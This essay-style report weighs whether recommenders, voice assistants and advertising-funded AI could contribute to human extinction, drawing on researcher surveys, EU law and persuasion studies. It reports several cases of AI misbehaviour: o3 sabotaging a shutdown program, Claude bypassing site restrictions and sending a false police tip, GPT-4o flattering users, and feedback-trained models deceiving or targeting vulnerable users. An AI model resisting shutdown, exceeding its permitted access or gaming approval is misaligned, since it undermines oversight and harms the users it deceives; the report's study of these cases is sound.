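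Strategic awareness, the third of Carlsmith's conditions, has changed most since the click predictor. General-purpose models can explain what an off switch is for and what happens when someone presses it. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Researchers still argue about whether it was avoiding shutdown or just trying to finish the problems.

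So the reassurance about the old smart speaker doesn't apply to the model behind the new one. The remaining reassurance is that the product has little power. The actions Apple lists for Siri AI include sharing photos and splitting a bill, but not copying the model to another computer or controlling the servers it runs on.

**Unintended actions on real websites.** The best recent evidence about agents of this kind is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

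Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. In one case, which Fortune reported that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

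None of this happened in Alexa+, and Amazon decides which Claude models it uses and which tools they get. But home assistants routinely do similar things, since booking a plumber also means filling in a form on somebody else's website. In most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. That looks like a mild form of the reasoning in Bostrom's argument, in which an agent treats whatever blocks its task as a problem to solve, but it is far from seeking power. Claude was trying to finish small jobs, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the access was for anything else.

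Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September, in which its models took real offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It found that Claude had never tried to hide what it did in those earlier incidents, and had sometimes tried to stop the task. It thought the same misbehaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it depends on how people use the model, which a company can change by giving an assistant new tools in a software update.

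The small number of model families creates another risk. There are more than 600 million Alexa devices, according to *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS. Apple's models are derived from Google's. When every manufacturer wrote its own command software, a flaw in one product usually stayed there, but a flaw in a widely used model could appear in speakers, phones and office software in the same week. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harm depends on this kind of connection.

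### What happens when a model learns from users' approval

Feeds learn from clicks, and companies can train chatbots on a similar signal, such as the thumbs-up button under each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and later said it believed that training on this kind of feedback had contributed to the problem.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that kept flattery in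 check. The update had done well in automated tests, and early users seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

A chatbot trained to raise a score has the same problem YouTube had with clickbait, but it has many more ways to raise its score than a feed does, because it can write anything.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took small language models that had already been through ordinary safety training and trained them further to win approval from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with bookings or advice on a decision. The models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. One told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

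The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote, and behaved normally with almost everybody else. To see why training would favour this, suppose that honest answers win approval 70% of the time, while harmful flattery wins it 90% of the time from the vulnerable 2% and 20% of the time from the rest. Flattering everyone would lower average approval to about 21%, but flattering only the vulnerable users would raise it to 70.4%. A company looking at its average would see a small improvement, and a tester posing as a typical customer would notice nothing.

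As in the recommender experiments, these users were simulated, here by another language model. Real people are harder to read, and real companies train on much more than approval. Still, the GPT-4o episode involved real ratings and a real product. There is also evidence that people like flattery and are worse for it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers higher and trusted it more.

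An assistant doesn't have to learn this way. Apple says it does not train its models on users' interactions with them, which would rule out a thumbs-up reward of the kind OpenAI used. But companies that sell advertising or subscriptions have a reason to prefer an assistant that people keep coming back to. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not affect its answers.

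### How persuasive are chatbots?

RAND's team and Carlsmith both count persuasion among the abilities that could make an AI dangerous, and language models are now better at it than most people.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters because it measures behavior, while most persuasion studies measure only survey answers.

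*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested 19 models in conversations about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded mainly by packing their answers with facts and claims. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little, so the data that feeds and advert systems keep about each user may be less useful for changing minds than many people fear.

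People in these experiments knew they were discussing politics. A home assistant could be more worrying if it slipped arguments into its answers to ordinary requests over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

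One likely reason for the gap is that a chatbot that argues openly can present all its arguments at once to someone who is paying attention, while a covert one has to wait for the subject to come up and then be subtle. The result is reassuring about secret influence through everyday assistants, though it covers only one policy over two months. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if one company's assistant moved a whole country in the same direction. But covert persuasion seems weak at present, and the stronger method, open persuasion, requires people to sit through what they can recognise as an argument.

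Getting somebody to help with mass murder is much harder than changing their view of a policy, but the studies do suggest that general-purpose models are more persuasive than any feed. If an assistant tried to recruit people for something dangerous, it would probably do so in conversation, and the company running it could in principle read the transcript.

### Where European law draws the line

European Union law deals with large feeds and powerful models separately, in two different acts, and both are in force.

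The Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer a version of the feed not based on profiling the user. Every year they must assess whether their services, including recommenders and advert systems, endanger elections, public health, public security or users' wellbeing, and then reduce the risks they find. They must also publish a searchable archive of adverts. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advert archive was inadequate.

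The AI Act has a tier for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs there if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models and protect them from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers should always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

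A recommender trained with 10²⁵ calculations would not be in this tier, because it can't do a wide range of tasks. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to list the recommenders of the largest social networks as "high-risk" AI, but the final law left them out. The AI Act does ban systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and that ban could cover a recommender. Proving that a recommender had distorted behaviour this way would be hard, for the same reasons that researchers struggle to tell whether a feed has changed its users.

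The two acts therefore separate a feed that may weaken public debate from a model that might help someone build a weapon. Products that combine the two are harder to classify. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X under the Digital Services Act, and extended an older one into X's recommender to cover its switch to a Grok-based system. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the Digital Services Act's threshold for a large search engine, but the model behind it falls under the AI Act. Siri AI could raise similar questions, but Apple (2026) said in June it would not initially offer the assistant on iPhones or iPads in the EU.

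### Do adverts pay for more dangerous AI?

A click predictor might contribute to extinction regardless of what it shows people, because it makes money that its owner may spend on far more capable AI.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $403 billion in 2025, including about $295 billion from advertising. It spent $91 billion on capital investment, mostly data centres and their equipment. Meta earned about $196 billion from adverts that year, nearly all its revenue, and invested $72 billion. Google's advertising business also supported the researchers who invented the transformer in 2017, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

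If a better advert model raised Meta's advertising income by 3%, the company would gain about $6 billion on 2025 figures, or 8% of what it invested that year. At most that much would go to frontier AI, because some of the money would cover other costs or go to shareholders, and many of the chips Meta buys also run its feeds and adverts.

How much advertising income affects the danger depends on what would have happened without it. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models with money from investors and customers, and Microsoft and Amazon paid for data centres largely with income from software and cloud services. If advertising income had vanished in 2015, powerful AI would probably still have arrived, perhaps some years later and from fewer companies. It is unclear whether a delay would have made it safer, since Google's income also pays for AI safety research.

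This funding link is more direct than the chain from a feed to a nuclear war, because no psychological experiment is needed to show that advertising pays for data centres. It is also much less specific, since cloud storage, office software and online shopping pay for frontier AI in the same way. A recommender that never changed a user's mind would still contribute as long as people clicked on the adverts.

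## What do researchers believe, and why do they disagree?

Several teams have asked AI researchers how likely AI is to end humanity, but none of the main surveys asked about recommenders, voice assistants or advert systems, so nobody knows what share of researchers think these systems could contribute to extinction. Researchers appear to disagree, judging by the conflicting arguments published on the question. The surveys are still worth examining because people often quote their figures as if they applied to everything called "AI".

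### What the surveys asked

The most quoted figure, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The group invited around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues and paid those who took part. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% according to its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably still more likely to reply, since many already knew about the survey. It argues that there were too few of them to change the result much.

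One version of the question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. For example, if eight out of ten researchers say 5%, one says 50% and one says 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents slightly different wordings, and the median answer to one of these was 10%.

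The question is about future advances, so the answers provide little evidence about the feeds people were already using in 2023. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. AI Impacts asked about everyday dangers separately, and Gizmodo reported that more than 80% of respondents were seriously concerned about misinformation, but AI Impacts did not ask whether misinformation could help cause extinction.

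In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he doubted that most people answering such surveys were "performing a careful risk analysis". AI Impacts' own checks partly support him. The group tested whether worried people had skewed the result by looking separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the figure doesn't depend on a few campaigners, but many respondents had barely considered the question.

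*What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), analysed 4,260 replies from people who had posted AI papers online. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. These results are compatible with the other survey's, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos at the next election, which are almost certain to appear.

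O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The replies they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. The team collected the replies in June and July 2024, so the results predate most of AI's recent progress. Some answers mention feeds. One respondent worried about fake news on social media influencing how people vote, but their one-line answer doesn't show whether they think this could ever threaten humanity's survival.

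Of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), comes closest to addressing recommendation feeds. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then change their minds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

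One of the 18, with 12.8%, was false information that AI systems inadvertently generate or spread. This would include a recommender that promoted a false rumour, but also a chatbot that made one up. When the experts chose their three biggest concerns, 21.6% included "loss of consensus reality", meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts.

This study defined "catastrophic" much more broadly than most discussions of extinction do. It included any event that caused more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, as Hurricane Katrina did. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

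Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event about AI and existential risk, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while forecasters with the best track records put it at about 0.4%. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates had barely moved closer together.

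Researchers still use the 2023 survey as their benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement with some of those people is not independent evidence.

### Which AI the warnings are about

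The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, reprinted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't define AI, but the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, introduced it as a way to discuss the most severe risks of *advanced* AI. Someone could therefore sign it without having any opinion about recommendation engines such as Netflix's. The statement also gives no probability, so a signatory could think extinction very unlikely and still consider it worth preventing.

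Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The report covers general-purpose AI, which includes the models behind Siri AI and Alexa+ but not a model that only predicts clicks. Its subjects include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the effect of AI companions on people's autonomy. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

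More recent warnings are narrower still. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow down "automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They think such AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI.

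### Four positions

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, think the danger comes from machines more intelligent than people. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. He agrees with Bostrom that a capable agent would seek control whatever its goal, and adds that there are very few cases where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

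Bengio emphasizes agency, arguing that AI becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence with goals. He has proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. An ordinary click predictor has one thing in common with this design, which he considers safe, because it also only makes predictions. A feed may still be bad for its users, but the similarity suggests that Hinton and Bengio's argument is not about feeds.

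Others think today's systems already contribute to the danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat current AI as a risk factor, and Kasirzadeh thinks its smaller harms could accumulate. Neither paper denies that a superintelligence could kill everyone. Some people who doubt that scenario also hold a version of this view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), cites a suggestion by RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux that AI could cause a slow-moving disaster by making existing problems worse.

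Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, reject the framing of AI as an extinction risk. In March 2023, they and two colleagues published a reply to an open letter that had called for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms of AI are real and present, and result from what companies do. Their examples included the exploitation of workers, synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power among a few people. Gebru has also questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI companies, praise the technology and then warn that it might end the world.

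Their disagreement with Hinton is partly about the technology. In an earlier paper, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, the models combine pieces of text without understanding them. If such systems will always work this way, fear of a superintelligence is misplaced. Otherwise, the danger Hinton describes might also be real, though that wouldn't make the harms Gebru and Bender list any less real.

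*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were. In their view, even very capable methods take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations have to test them, adapt to them and work out who is liable when they fail. This gives people time to respond. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than concentrate on preventing one superintelligence, and they think ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and regulation can keep AI under control.

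Narayanan, who also wrote the Knight Institute's essay on how recommenders work, takes the problems with feeds seriously. He and Kapoor expect AI to cause serious social harm, much as industrialisation did, but they expect institutions to be able to deal with it. Companies have changed what their feeds reward several times, which gives this view some support. Critics can point to Myanmar, where neither Facebook's moderators nor the country's institutions contained the damage.

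O'Donovan and colleagues think their respondents mostly see AI as "normal" in this sense. That may go too far, because they asked respondents for only a single worry, and 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Part of Gebru's criticism is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, a claim researchers can test. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has made the same point and calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

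Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern.

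This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and one fear displaces another, but not against every version. Reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for years, and the public doesn't decide what a parliamentary committee discusses or which research a foundation funds. A committee with time for only one subject has to choose, even if all its members worry about both.

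Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the critics' argument as four claims about talk of extinction: that it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI while neglecting the present. They found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction.

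They also point to California as evidence that concern about extinction has not crowded out everything else. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one that concentrated on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

The paper's evidence consists mainly of examples like this one, and a few laws can't show how much attention present harms would otherwise have received. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. A developer with a limited budget might have to choose between cleaning biased material out of its training data, which helps people now, and working on how to control future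 systems.

For recommendation engines, the trade-off between addressing present harms and long-term risks may be smaller than either side assumes. A regulator needs access to the platform's data to find out whether a feed spreads incitement, regardless of whether the concern is riots this year or the stability of governments in 2050.

### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

People who hold these positions clashed publicly in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That summer, both had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

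Coxon also wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the probability of this at more than 10% within ten years. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

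Outside Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, had described a slow loss of control in 2019. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

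Fortune (2026) pointed out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but that more people heard it this time. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views overnight. X's recommender presumably helped spread it, since its published weights favor posts that make people reply and copy the link.

Critics replied that the companies gain from sounding dangerous, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had called his warning "not a marketing stunt", and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. That answers the charge against him, but not against colleagues who stayed. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising. This seems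 right, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a broader objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry has taught the public to treat its employees as the experts on what AI will do. He quotes Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People who train models know what unreleased models can do, which outsiders mostly don't. But they have no special knowledge of how a pathogen spreads, how governments behave in a crisis or how many people would survive, and RAND's analysis of extinction depended on such questions. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

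In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Anthropic's remaining staff more shocking than the resignation. Someone who believes a project has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody needs an extraordinary reason to keep working on it. AI companies usually justify their work by saying that less careful competitors would build the technology anyway.

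Hubinger, one of the most alarmed people at Anthropic, wrote in a reply that NDTV quoted, "I think the risk from present models is low." He explained that he was worried about a superintelligence created by AI that improves itself. Since he considers the risk low even for the most capable models of 2026, his warning gives no reason to fear that a smart speaker or a click predictor will kill anyone by itself.

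### Facts, definitions and priorities

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could settle them. One is whether AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Some might answer differently now, because Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a year of leaps since the survey in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research. Another factual question is whether feeds make governments less stable, but answering it requires experiments on whole communities, which hardly anyone has run.

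People also start from different information. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to Bostrom's argument, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. We can't tell from the survey whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read them. Two experts could also disagree about AI in general because they have different systems in mind. A film recommender, for example, is much more like a controllable tool than an uncontrollable agent.

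Other disagreements are about words. Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. People also use "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's estimate of how likely AI is to end badly, to mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects many of these estimates and warns that the definition of doom varies. The table shows what some well-known estimates refer to.

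| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Below 0.01% | "Doom", without a precise definition |
| AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
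| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Paul Christiano, in 2023 | 20% | Most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, in 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period |

Christiano gave both of his figures at the same time, and one is more than twice the other. Even the lower one is the chance that most people die, which is not extinction. LeCun and Hubinger, however, would still disagree if they shared a definition of "doom", because no definition brings 0.01% anywhere near 10%.

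The word "contribute" causes the most confusion in the debate about feeds and assistants. Hinton could accept every fact in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper and still say that recommenders don't cause extinction, because he is thinking of the machine that does the killing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would reply that they never said recommenders cause extinction, only that they could contribute to it.

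People who agree about the facts and definitions can still disagree about priorities. Suppose everyone accepted that feeds add 1 in 2 million to the yearly chance of extinction, a figure based on Ord's estimate and an invented effect on the risk of war. Someone who cares most about future generations might think that justifies a large research programme, or might rather spend the money on superintelligence, where the estimated risk is thousands of times higher. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might leave the matter to ordinary regulators. Someone who shares Gebru's priorities could want stricter rules for feeds than either of them because of what happened to the Rohingya, and would want the same rules even if feeds added no risk of extinction.
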